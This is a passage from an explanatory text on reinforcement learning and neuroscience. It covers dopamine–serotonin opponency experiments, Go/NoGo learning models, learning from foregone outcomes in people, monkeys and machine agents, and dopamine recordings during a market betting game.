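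The theory is also hard to refute, because many ways of dividing the error between dopamine and serotonin give the same difference. For example, an ordinary learner gives a value of −1 to a cue that cancels a reward, like the wormhole in the apple. When the cue appears alone and nothing happens, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, but recordings showed no rise in dopamine at that moment. Daw and colleagues kept the theory by assigning the whole error to a dip in serotonin, which nobody had measured. They suggest that the missing dopamine burst may explain why such cues keep their effect even after an animal has encountered them alone many times.

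### From value to action

In *Opponency Revisited*, Boureau and Dayan (2010) reject the 2002 theory, which Dayan had helped develop, as untenable, partly because it ignores built-in responses. Animals approach signs of food and freeze or flee from threats without learning that these actions are beneficial. Boureau and Dayan therefore describe dopamine and serotonin along two axes, one from reward to punishment and the other from vigorous action to inhibition.

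| Aim | By acting | By holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a reward | press a lever for food | wait quietly for food |
| Avoid a punishment | press a lever to prevent a shock | freeze until a predator has passed |

Built-in biases link reward with action and punishment with holding back, so many experiments test only those two pairings. If serotonin rises while an animal freezes, the rise could reflect either the threat or the stillness. By 2010, experiments that separated value from action had begun to cast doubt on value as the main axis. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) later compared L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, with citalopram, which raises serotonin, and found that the drugs had different but not opposite effects.

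On the second axis, average reward also affects vigour, or how fast an animal acts. If an animal earns 2 units of reward per second on average, it forgoes 10 units during a five-second delay, so it should act faster when the average is high. Niv and colleagues had linked this effect to dopamine, proposing that slow changes in dopamine represent average reward. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a matching proposal, in which slow changes in serotonin represent average punishment and reduce vigour. The 2002 theory assigned the two averages the other way round.

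The anatomy doesn't settle whether dopamine and serotonin act as opponents. Serotonin neurons can inhibit the dopamine system, but *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* leaves open whether dopamine neurons also inhibit the serotonin system. Dopamine transporters sometimes carry serotonin into dopamine terminals, so the two chemicals can also mix.

### Go and NoGo weights

Opposition is also possible with dopamine alone, because D1 and D2 cells in the striatum respond to it in opposite ways. Collins and Frank's 2014 model OpAL, short for "opponent actor learning", gives each action a Go weight G and a NoGo weight N, which stand for these two cell types. A separate value estimate supplies the prediction error, and both weights change with it:

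G ← G + ηGδ

N ← N − ηNδ.

The learner then chooses according to β_G G − β_N N. Dopamine also affects these coefficients. A high level at the time of choice raises β_G, which gives the Go weights more influence, and a low level raises β_N.

Each weight is multiplied by its own current size in the update, and without this N would be a mirror image of G and add no information. Take two poor levers, one of which pays on 2 of 10 pulls and the other on 1 of 10. Suppose each payment multiplies G by 1.1 and N by 0.9, each failure does the reverse, and all weights start at 1. (This holds the size of the errors fixed, which the full model does not.)

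| Lever | G after 10 pulls | N after 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| pays 2 times | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| pays 1 time | 0.43 | 2.12 |
| Gap | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The NoGo weights separate the levers about four times as well as the Go weights. When both levers give frequent rewards (8 and 9 times), the Go weights separate them better. A learner should therefore rely on NoGo weights when rewards are rare and on Go weights when they are common.

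Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, make this their central argument. In their extended model, the dopamine level rises and falls with the richness of the environment, which amplifies the more informative set of weights. They report that the model outperformed other learners in simulations, especially when rewards were sparse and there were many possible actions. These results show that opponent weights can be useful, but not that brains adjust dopamine for this purpose. The multiplication can also shrink both weights over a long history of mixed outcomes, because one good and one bad surprise of equal size leave each weight at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

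### Changing dopamine and serotonin in the same mouse

Until recently, nobody could control dopamine and serotonin separately in the same animal. Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, bred mice in which they could do this with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. They traced the dopamine and serotonin neurons to the nucleus accumbens and recorded activity there as the mice learned that a tone and a flashing light came before a sweet drink. The drink raised dopamine and lowered serotonin.

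They then suppressed these responses by reducing the dopamine burst and by stimulating the serotonin neurons so that the dip disappeared. Removing either response alone impaired learning modestly, while removing both disrupted it profoundly. *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, Weiler's account published by Stanford, states that neither signal alone was enough for learning, but the study's abstract does not support this.

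In the reverse experiment, the researchers created the signals artificially. A dopamine burst together with a serotonin dip was enough for mice to learn new associations, and it reinforced behaviour more strongly than either signal alone. When mice were placed in a box whose parts were paired with a dopamine boost, a serotonin dip or both, they preferred the part with both.

This is direct evidence for opponency, because the two signals moved in opposite directions and pushing each one in its natural direction had the same effect on behaviour. The result fits the 2002 equations, in which an unexpected reward raises dopamine and slightly lowers serotonin. However, the experiments concerned rewards, so they do not show that serotonin carries an error about punishment, and they did not test the slow averages. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote both the 2002 theory and its revision, said in The Transmitter's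 *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* that the work "partially recapitulates" the earlier proposal.

Alternatively, the mice may have failed to learn because they found the sugar water less pleasant. They drank less of it when the team suppressed both signals, and a mouse that enjoys a reward less would learn less from it even if its learning mechanism were intact.

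The result may not hold in other brain regions. The neuroscientist Ilana Witten pointed out to The Transmitter that serotonin prevents neurons in the lateral habenula from firing in bursts, which should increase dopamine activity. Stimulating serotonin neurons can also be rewarding. *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* reports that mice of one genetic line worked to stimulate these neurons, while mice of another line did not.

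### The cells on which serotonin opposes dopamine

Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in a follow-up study, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*. They first mapped serotonin receptors in the mouse striatum and found them in more than 90% of its main output cells. D2 cells were richest in receptor types that excite a cell, while D1 cells had a more balanced mixture.

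The team then applied each chemical to slices of the nucleus accumbens. Cells in these slices are normally silent, so the team added a drug that made them fire so that both increases and decreases in firing would be visible.

| Chemical | D1 cells | D2 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | more active | less active |
| Serotonin | no significant change | more active |

Blocking serotonin receptors 2A and 2C eliminated serotonin's effect on D2 cells. In live mice, a drug that increases serotonin in the striatum left the total number of active cells about the same but shifted activity from D1 towards D2 cells.

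The behavioural test used cocaine, which releases both dopamine and serotonin. If serotonin limits the reward by exciting D2 cells, then removing its 2C receptor from those cells should make cocaine more rewarding. The team disabled the receptor's gene in either D1 or D2 cells and gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in one part of a box. Mice that lacked the receptor in D2 cells developed a stronger preference for that part than control mice did, but mice that lacked it in D1 cells did not.

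This is stronger evidence for opponency than recordings of opposite responses alone, because it identifies cells on which the two chemicals have opposite effects and shows that this opposition matters for behaviour. But the opposition is asymmetric, because serotonin does not reverse dopamine's effect on D1 cells. In the OpAL model's terms, serotonin strengthens NoGo without weakening Go much.

### Food, company and shock in rats

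The same lever press can earn a reward or prevent a punishment, which helps separate value from action. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained rats to press one lever for a food pellet, another for 15 seconds of contact with a familiar rat, and a third to avoid or stop mild shocks. A warning tone preceded the shocks, and the rat could prevent them by pressing the lever in the ten seconds before they began.

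In the nine rats with usable recordings, dopamine rose when the food or social lever appeared and kept rising or stayed high until the press. It fell at the warning tone, when the shock lever appeared and when the shock started. All three tasks required a press, so the fast dopamine response depended on the type of outcome and not just on preparing to act. This favours the value axis, though the tasks also differed in their sounds and in how long the rats waited before pressing.

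When shock avoidance was the only task in a session, dopamine fell at the warning tone by more than two standard deviations of the background noise in 46% of trials. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can therefore fall in response to bad news, at least when averaged across many nerve endings, but the experiment doesn't show that the receiving cells use this signal.

Other results fit a simple value signal less well. When each session had only one type of reward, the food lever caused a larger dopamine response than the social lever, in line with the rats' known preference for food. When all three tasks were mixed in one session, the response to the food lever fell by about half and the difference between the two levers disappeared. Chow and colleagues always ran the single-task sessions first, so the order may have contributed to this change.

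The drop at the warning tone also conflicts with three earlier rat studies. In two, dopamine rose at warning signals when rats went on to avoid the shock, and in the third, stimulating dopamine neurons during the warning improved avoidance. Those studies used shocks about twice as strong, and two of them trained the rats only on avoidance.

None of this tests opponency between dopamine and serotonin. Chow and colleagues also recorded serotonin but left out the data because the measurements needed further validation. They found a single channel that moves up for rewards and down for threats.

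### Reward and punishment errors in the human cortex

Surgeons place electrodes in the brains of some patients with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, asked 20 such patients to choose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol won €1 on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In other pairs, the symbols lost €1 with the same chances. The patients learned equally well from gains and losses, choosing correctly about 71% of the time in each case, but took longer to choose when avoiding losses (1.09 seconds compared with 0.70).

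The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to the choices and looked for brain activity that followed its prediction errors. The ventromedial prefrontal and lateral orbitofrontal cortex, at the front and underside of the brain, followed reward errors more closely, while the anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex followed punishment errors more closely.

This supports separate channels but not opponency. In all four regions, activity rose after both unexpected gains and unexpected losses, and the regions differed only in how strongly they responded to each. In an opponent system, one kind of surprise should raise activity and the other lower it, or one region's activity should counteract the effect of another's. The recordings also measured electrical activity in the cortex, so they do not show what dopamine or serotonin was doing.

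### When past punishment disrupts reward learning

Fully separate channels would let a person learn about an option's rewards without interference from its punishments. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms*, tested this in four experiments with 159 people. Participants chose between symbols A and B, which differed in their chance of winning money, and between B and C, which differed in their chance of causing a loss or pain. B never brought a punishment when it was paired with A, so the best strategy in that pair was to ignore B's punishments in the other.

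People chose correctly less often between A and B than in a comparison pair with the same chances of winning. One symbol in the comparison pair also appeared in a punishment pair, but that pair led to punishment less often overall than the pair of B and C. B's link with reward, however, did not impair choices between B and C. The interference with choices between A and B was strongest when 25 Taiwan dollars were at stake and not significant when the stake was 1 dollar.

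These results rule out complete separation, but they do not fit simple opponency either. A two-stream learner that subtracts B's punishment estimate from its reward estimate should choose B less often. That would have improved people's choices in the first experiment, where B was the worse of the two reward options, and worsened them in the second, where B was the better one. People did worse than in the comparison pair in both experiments, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them.

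The researchers' explanation is that a history of punishment makes people explore more. They counted any choice of the option with the lower estimated value as exploration, so the term covers mistakes as well as deliberate tests. Exploration increased more in people who were more averse to losses in a separate task, but their loss aversion did not predict how much their performance suffered.

In the last experiment, 34 people took amisulpride, which blocks D2 and the related D3 dopamine receptors, and 38 took a placebo. At the higher stake, the placebo group showed the usual interference, but the amisulpride group did not. The drug had no detectable effect on ordinary reward or punishment learning. Dopamine therefore seems to affect how the two histories interact, not only how people learn from rewards. The direction of the drug's effect is hard to explain with a simple Go and NoGo account.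 Dopamine normally inhibits D2 cells, so blocking their receptors should make those cells more active and increase the influence of past punishment, yet the interference disappeared.

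## Learning from the outcomes of actions not taken

Most of the learners described so far update only the action they took. Some learners can also find out what the other actions would have brought. For example, an investor who buys one share can look up the prices of all the others. In other tasks, these outcomes can only be estimated, as when a doctor gives a patient one drug and cannot observe how the same patient would have done on another.

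### The paired update

When a learner sees both levers' payments, one pull can update both estimates. With c for the chosen action and u for the unchosen one, the updates are

Q_c ← Q_c + η_c(R_c − Q_c)

Q_u ← Q_u + η_u(R_u − Q_u).

Each action's estimate moves towards that action's outcome. The second bracket compares the foregone outcome with what the learner expected from the action not taken, so it is not a counterfactual prediction error.

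The earlier learner started with estimates of 0 and kept pulling the lever that gave a reward of 3 instead of the one that gave 8. The paired update would prevent this. With learning rates of 0.1, the first pull changes the estimates to 0.3 and 0.8, so the learner switches immediately. Foregone outcomes also help a learner recover from bad luck. If a good action gives low rewards at first, a learner that doesn't see foregone outcomes may avoid it and never discover the mistake.

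In a task with several steps, learning from an action not taken requires both the foregone reward and the state that action would have led to, because the update includes the value of that state.

### What full feedback is worth

Theorists measure the benefit by regret, which is the total reward of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's total. Suppose a learner chooses among K actions for T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the regret of the best methods grows in proportion to √(T ln K) if the learner sees the reward of every action after each round, and √(TK) if it sees only the reward of the action it chose. The table compares the two rates, ignoring constants.

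| Actions | Regret with partial feedback, relative to full | Rounds needed for the same average regret, relative to full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 | 12 times | 145 times |

Full feedback provides information about all K actions in every round, whereas under partial feedback the T observations are divided among the actions. A learner can estimate the missing rewards by dividing each observed reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it and recording 0 for the other actions. If it pulls a lever 10% of the time and the lever gives a reward of 8, it records 80 on those pulls and 0 on the rest. The average is correct, but the individual records are very noisy, especially for actions that are rarely chosen.

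### Experience-weighted attraction

In many games, a player who sees the opponent's move can work out what each of their own other moves would have earned. Older theories of how people learn in games differed on whether players use this information. In reinforcement theories, players respond only to the payoffs they receive, while in belief learning they predict the opponent's next move from past moves, which has the same effect as counting the payoffs of unchosen moves in full.

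Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combine the two. Each action j has an attraction A_j, and players choose actions with higher attractions more often. After each round,

N ← ρN_old + 1

A_j ← [φN_old A_j + w_j π_j]/N.

Here π_j is the payoff that action j earned or would have earned. The weight w_j is 1 for the chosen action and δ for the others. N measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. Setting δ and ρ to 0 gives pure reinforcement, and setting δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ gives belief learning.

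Suppose φ = ρ = 0.9, N has settled at 10, and the left and right levers have attractions of 5 and 6. The player pulls the left lever. Its attraction becomes (0.9 × 10 × 5 + 3)/10 = 4.8. The right lever's attraction becomes 6.2 if δ = 1, 5.8 if δ = 0.5 and 5.4 if δ = 0.

At δ = 1, the results are the same as those of the paired update with a learning rate of 0.1. At δ = 0.5, the right lever's attraction falls even though the lever would have paid 8, because δ reduces the foregone payoff to 4. If the player keeps pulling left, the attraction approaches 4. With a low learning rate for unchosen actions, the estimate would still approach 8, but more slowly.

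A player with δ below 3/8 can therefore get stuck on the left lever, whose attraction settles at 3. If both payoffs were 10 higher, this could happen at any δ below about 0.72, so the result again depends on where zero is set.

Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to people's choices in constant-sum games, a coordination game and a number-guessing game. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give foregone payoffs about half the weight of payoffs they received. Their estimates of φ were between 0.8 and 1. The combined rule generally did better than either special case, although belief learning did better in some of the constant-sum games.

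### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) analysed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, chooses actions using forgone payoffs. In its simplest form, the learner keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more that action would have earned than the one it took. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with a probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it can choose at random.

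In rock–paper–scissors, a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Three rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Learner | Opponent | Payoff | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | paper | rock | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first round, paper would have drawn, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The learner therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3 in the second round. It plays scissors and loses to rock, which adds 1 to rock's total and 2 to paper's. The probabilities for the third round are therefore 1/6 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/3 for scissors. The learner then wins with paper, which lowers the other two totals.

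The learner is now certain to play paper next. If the opponent plays scissors, the totals become 2, 3 and 1, and the learner goes back to choosing at random among all three actions.

The learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. The rule has no learning rate to tune, but its regret bound grows as √(TK) even with full feedback, so other methods have better guarantees when there are many actions.

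In Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, a player compares each alternative only with the action they last took, using only the past rounds in which they took that action. If every player follows this procedure, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain by consistently replacing one action with another.

### People learn values relative to the alternatives

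Experiments show that people use forgone outcomes, but this information can distort their judgement. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues asked 28 people to choose one symbol from each pair they were shown. In reward pairs, one symbol won €0.50 on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In punishment pairs, the symbols lost €0.50 with the same probabilities. For half of the pairs, people saw only the outcome of their choice, and for the rest they saw both outcomes. Only the chosen outcome affected their pay.

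Seeing both outcomes raised the share of correct choices from 73% to 83% in reward pairs and from 74% to 86% in punishment pairs. In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, monkeys also chose more accurately when they saw both outcomes, and they used the unchosen option's outcome to update their preferences.

Surprisingly, people learned equally well from gains and losses. Under ordinary Q-learning with partial feedback, a person who has found the better symbol in a reward pair keeps choosing it, so its estimated value rises towards 37.5 cents. In a punishment pair, they stop choosing the worse symbol before its estimated value has fallen to −37.5 cents. The gap between the two symbols' estimates therefore stays smaller in the punishment pair, and choices there should be less accurate.

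Palminteri's team explained the equal performance with a model that also learns the average value V of each pair and subtracts it from every outcome. In a punishment pair, V approaches −25 cents, so avoiding a loss counts as a gain of 25 cents. When only one outcome is visible, the model replaces the missing outcome with its current estimate for the unchosen symbol. The average fitted learning rates were 0.20 for the chosen symbol, 0.16 for the unchosen one and 0.34 for V.

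Subtracting the same V from both symbols in a pair does not change which one is better, but it makes their values no longer comparable with those of other pairs. A surprise test of all the symbols from the last session showed this effect. A symbol that won on 25% of trials was worth 12.5 cents on average, and one that lost on 25% was worth −12.5 cents. Among symbols learned with full feedback, people picked the losing symbol in 61% of its comparisons and the winning one in only 40%. With partial feedback, the figures were 45% and 51%.

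This is the same kind of mistake as choosing the room with levers worth 6 and 0 over the room with levers worth 8 and 3. Full feedback helped people choose within a pair, but it also gave them a clearer idea of each pair's average, which made the symbols harder to compare with symbols from other pairs.

### Confirmation bias

People may also give unequal weight to good and bad news about an option, as some of the two-rate learners did. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the kind of news that gets more weight depends on whether the person chose that option. In each of two experiments, 20 people made 192 choices each between symbols that won or lost a point. They saw only the outcome of their own choice in the first experiment and the outcomes of both options in the second.

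The researchers fitted the paired update with four learning rates, one each for positive and negative errors about the chosen and unchosen symbols. In both experiments, people learned more from positive than from negative errors about the symbol they chose. For the unchosen symbol, they learned more from negative errors. They therefore gave more weight to outcomes that suggested they had chosen correctly. A model with only two rates, one for confirming and one for disconfirming outcomes, fitted the choices best after a penalty for extra parameters.

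The researchers split the second group into a more biased half and a less biased half. They measured the bias as the difference between the confirming and disconfirming rates, divided by their sum. This measure averaged 0.72 in the more biased half and 0.36 in the other. At these averages, the confirming rate would be about six times the disconfirming rate in the more biased half and about twice the disconfirming rate in the other.

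A calculation shows what such a bias does. Suppose outcomes are +1 or −1, the confirming rate is three times the disconfirming rate, and the person keeps choosing the same symbol. The estimates settle at these values:

| Chosen symbol wins | Other symbol wins | Estimate for chosen | Estimate for other | Gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
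| 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the bias exaggerates a real difference, so someone who sometimes chooses at random chooses correctly more often. In the second row, it creates a preference between equal symbols. In the third, the chosen symbol is worse, but the person sees no difference and has little reason to switch.

The experiments fit this pattern. People with a stronger bias developed stronger preferences between symbols that each won half the time. They did about as well as others when the odds stayed the same, but worse after the researchers swapped the odds of two symbols halfway through. The bias could therefore be useful in stable conditions. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites research from the past decade that suggests the bias can improve individual decisions.

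#### Biased learning or habit

A person might also repeat choices out of habit, whatever the outcomes. Sugawara and Katahira (2021) argue in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* that much of the apparent bias comes from this habit. Their model gives each option a "choice trace", which rises towards 1 when a person chooses it and falls towards 0 when they choose the other option. A higher trace makes the person more likely to choose the option again.

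Simulated learners that had only habits wrongly appeared to have a confirmation bias when fitted with a model that left out habit. Likewise, learners that had only the bias appeared to have habits when the model left out biased learning. A model with both features could distinguish the two kinds of learner.

The researchers then ran a similar task online with 143 people for each type of feedback. They found a clear confirmation bias when the model left out habit, but the bias disappeared when they added a choice trace that built up over several choices. The 2017 study had also tested a model with repetition, but it included only the last choice.

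When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed the 2017 data, the bias with partial feedback disappeared. With full feedback, the overall pattern was much weaker but still significant (p = 0.03), although neither the difference for chosen symbols nor the one for unchosen symbols was significant on its own. They concluded that habit explained most of the behaviour. But their method does not always remove unequal learning rates. The larger rate for negative errors remained in the data from Niv's 2012 experiment on risk.

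Other evidence suggests that biased learning is real. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* describes four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when they were told what to choose. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a recent meta-analysis that detected both biased learning and habit. The 2017 study therefore probably overestimated the bias by leaving out longer-lasting habits.

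### Guessing an outcome that nobody showed

People also revise their opinion of an unchosen option without seeing its outcome. In *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* (Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), 178 people played a game with four cards. On each trial, they chose between two random cards and saw only the chosen card's outcome. When the rejected card reappeared on the next trial beside a third card, people chose it 43% of the time if their previous choice had earned a reward and 49% of the time if it had not.

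The cards' chances of reward were independent, so people could learn nothing about one card from another's success. In a similar experiment with 49 people, the instructions emphasised this, but the figures were still 45% and 51%.

People may imagine the opposite outcome for the rejected card, but Ben-Artzi and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn separate values for choosing and rejecting each card. A reward after choosing A over B then makes rejecting B more attractive in future. The effect did not depend on how long people took to decide or how similar the cards' true values were, which counts against it coming from memories formed while weighing up the options.

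### Hindsight relabelling

A machine learner can sometimes calculate a foregone outcome exactly by working out what reward its past actions would have earned under a different goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced this method. One of the paper's tasks amounts to a row of switches that the agent has to set to a target pattern by flipping one at a time. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the pattern matches. With 40 switches, there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the target and will receive −1 at practically every step.

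After a failed attempt, the method stores the experience again with the final pattern as the target. The agent reached that pattern, so the relabelled attempt counts as a success. Because its network takes the target as an input, the agent can apply what it learns about one target to others. Standard deep Q-learning solved the task with up to 13 switches, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50.

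The method needs a reward that the program can recalculate for any goal, and the goal must not affect how the environment responds. It can also overestimate actions whose outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and the designer relabels every attempt with the place it reached as its goal. Every relabelled attempt aimed at A then succeeds, so the agent cannot distinguish this action from one that always leads to A, even though it reaches A only half the time. Keeping the original attempts, including the failures, reduces this error.

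### Learned models and their errors

In other tasks, the agent has to predict what an untaken action would have done. It can train a model on its experience to predict the next state and reward for any action, and use these predictions as if they were real outcomes. Designers can use the same approach to estimate how a team would have performed if one member had acted differently.

Errors accumulate when the agent predicts several steps ahead. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets 10 steps in a row right about 60% of the time and 20 steps about 36% of the time. Short predictions from real states are therefore more reliable than long imagined sequences.

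Choosing the action with the best prediction adds another error. Suppose ten untaken actions are all worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 6.5, because the agent tends to select an action whose value the model overestimates. In offline learning, the agent cannot discover the mistake by trying the action.

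### Robust training and the ranking of untaken actions

A deep Q-learning network also makes predictions about actions the agent didn't take, because it outputs a value for every available action. Korkmaz (2026) claims in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that a common safety technique damages these values.

Changes to an image too small for people to notice can make an agent choose a different action. Robust training addresses this known weakness by adding a penalty to the usual prediction error. For each state, the program searches for the small change to the input that brings another action's value closest to the top action's value, or furthest above it. It then trains the network to raise the top action's value relative to the other's. The penalty depends only on these two actions, so it doesn't keep the remaining actions in the right order.

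Korkmaz proves that this can reverse the order of the lower-ranked actions. The proof uses a task with two states and three actions, in which the best action in one state is the worst in the other. Suppose the true values in one state are 1, 0.10 and 0.09. Raising the value of each state's best action can reduce the penalty, but because the two states share parameters, it also raises the value of the worst action. The values might become 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099, so the second and third actions swap places. For small input changes, the penalty falls by more than the prediction error rises, so training favours the wrong order.

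To test this, Korkmaz trained agents on three Atari games and forced them to take either their second-ranked or their lowest-ranked action in a random share of states. The table shows the loss in score, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1. A loss of 0 means no drop in score, and a loss of 1 means the lowest possible score.

| Game | Standard: second-ranked | Standard: lowest-ranked | Robust: second-ranked | Robust: lowest-ranked |
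|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, taking the lowest-ranked action should reduce performance more than taking the second-ranked one. This was true for the standard agents, although the difference in Freeway was about the size of the measurement error. For the robust agents, taking the second-ranked action reduced performance more in all three games. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz reports similar differences between standard agents and agents trained with another robust method, RADIAL.

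The reversal within each robust agent is stronger evidence than the comparison between agents, because a robust agent may reach different states from a standard one, and a second choice may really be worse in those states. Random values would not produce the same reversal in every game, although Korkmaz describes the robust agents' values for untaken actions as random. The proof shows that robust training can misorder actions in one specially constructed task, so it does not establish that the problem is unavoidable.

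Ranking the other actions in the wrong order does not affect the score while the agent can take its top-ranked action, and Korkmaz reports that the robust and standard agents scored similarly in normal play. The error matters when that action is unavailable, or when a person or another program uses the values to choose a substitute.

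## Brain signals about foregone outcomes

People and monkeys choose better when they see what reward the other option would have given, so their brains must register this information. Researchers have looked for signals of it with brain scanners, single-neuron recordings, and electrodes that measure dopamine and serotonin during brain surgery. Much of this work uses the same game.

### The market betting game

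In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 54 people while they bet on markets. Each player started with $100, saw the recent prices of a real historical market, and bet from 0 to 100% of the money in steps of 10. Then the price moved, and a player who had bet 40% gained or lost 40% of the price change. Players made 20 bets in each of ten markets and took home their final balance.

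A bet does not affect the price, so the player can tell from each price change what any other bet would have returned. If r is the price change and b is the fraction bet, the outcome is br. Betting everything would have returned r, so the counterfactual prediction error (again foregone minus obtained) is r − br = r(1 − b). It is positive for a missed gain and negative for an avoided loss.

This definition always compares the outcome with betting everything, which is the best bet before a rise but the worst before a fall. A player who bets 90% before a 10% fall has an error of only −1, although betting nothing would have avoided a 9% loss. Montague and colleagues acknowledge that one could define many other counterfactual errors in this game.

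Lohrenz and colleagues define "fictive error" as the difference between the return a player got and one the player could have got. They found that these errors strongly predicted how players changed their bets and correlated with activity in brain regions that receive dopamine.

Three later studies with versions of this game show that the fictive error can affect behaviour separately from the ordinary prediction error:

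- Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, asked players to use reappraisal, a way of controlling emotions by thinking differently about events. This weakened the influence of fictive errors on their bets but not that of prediction errors.
- Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers’ brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, found a case in which the brain registers the error but behaviour does not follow it.
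- In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, players saw a partner's bet after they had already seen the price and their own result. The partner's bet told them nothing new about the market, yet the gap between the two results influenced their next bet and correlated with activity in the striatum. Neither effect appeared when the partner was a computer that bet at random.

Brain scans average over many neurons, but Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2009), in *Fictive reward signals in the anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded single neurons in monkeys during a choice task that revealed the rewards of the unchosen options. The neurons responded to these foregone rewards in the same way as to received rewards, and the monkeys adjusted their later choices. This kind of signal would suit a learner that uses the foregone outcome to update its estimate of the unchosen option. A learner that compares the two outcomes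 would need a signal that decreases as the foregone reward increases.

### Dopamine during the game

*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (Kishida, Saez and colleagues, 2016) reports a dopamine signal of that second kind. The 17 participants had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, and were having surgery to implant an electrode that treats the disease by stimulating the brain. During the operation, the team lowered a thin carbon fibre into the caudate or putamen, two parts of the striatum, and the patients played up to six markets of the betting game.

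The team swept the voltage at the fibre up and down ten times a second. Dopamine near the fibre gives up and regains electrons as the voltage changes, which alters the current. A statistical model estimated the dopamine level from the shape of the current. The team had trained this model in the laboratory with similar fibres in solutions of known concentration. Nobody could check the estimates inside a patient's brain, so they are best read as relative changes.

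The team used the player's average return so far in the same market as the expected outcome. To calculate the prediction error, they subtracted this average from the latest return and divided the result by the spread of earlier returns. Under the standard theory, dopamine should be higher after a positive error than after a negative one, but over all trials it did not differ significantly between the two.

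A pattern appeared when the team separated the trials by the size of the bet. They concluded that dopamine follows the prediction error minus the counterfactual prediction error. If the expected outcome is zero and we ignore the scaling, this is

br − r(1 − b).

A 10% price rise then gives these values:

| Bet | Outcome | Foregone part | Outcome minus foregone part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | +8 | −6 |
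| 50% | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 70% | +7 | +3 | +4 |
| 90% | +9 | +1 | +8 |

The player gains in every row, but dopamine should dip after the 20% bet and rise after the 90% bet. A 10% fall reverses all the signs, so dopamine should rise in a player who bet 20% and lost a little.

Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, compared the patients' dopamine with the brain scans of the 54 earlier volunteers. The table compares each signal after a positive prediction error with the same signal after a negative one.

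| Bet | Dopamine trials | Dopamine | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 440 | lower | higher |
| 60–80% | 343 | no significant difference | higher |
| 90–100% | 218 | higher | no significant difference |

The dopamine response reversed between small and large bets, as the formula predicts, but the scan signal did not. A scanner measures blood oxygen, which depends on much more than dopamine. In rats, for example, stimulating the prefrontal cortex weakens the scan signal that dopamine neurons produce in the striatum. The correlations from the 2007 study therefore do not show how dopamine responded.

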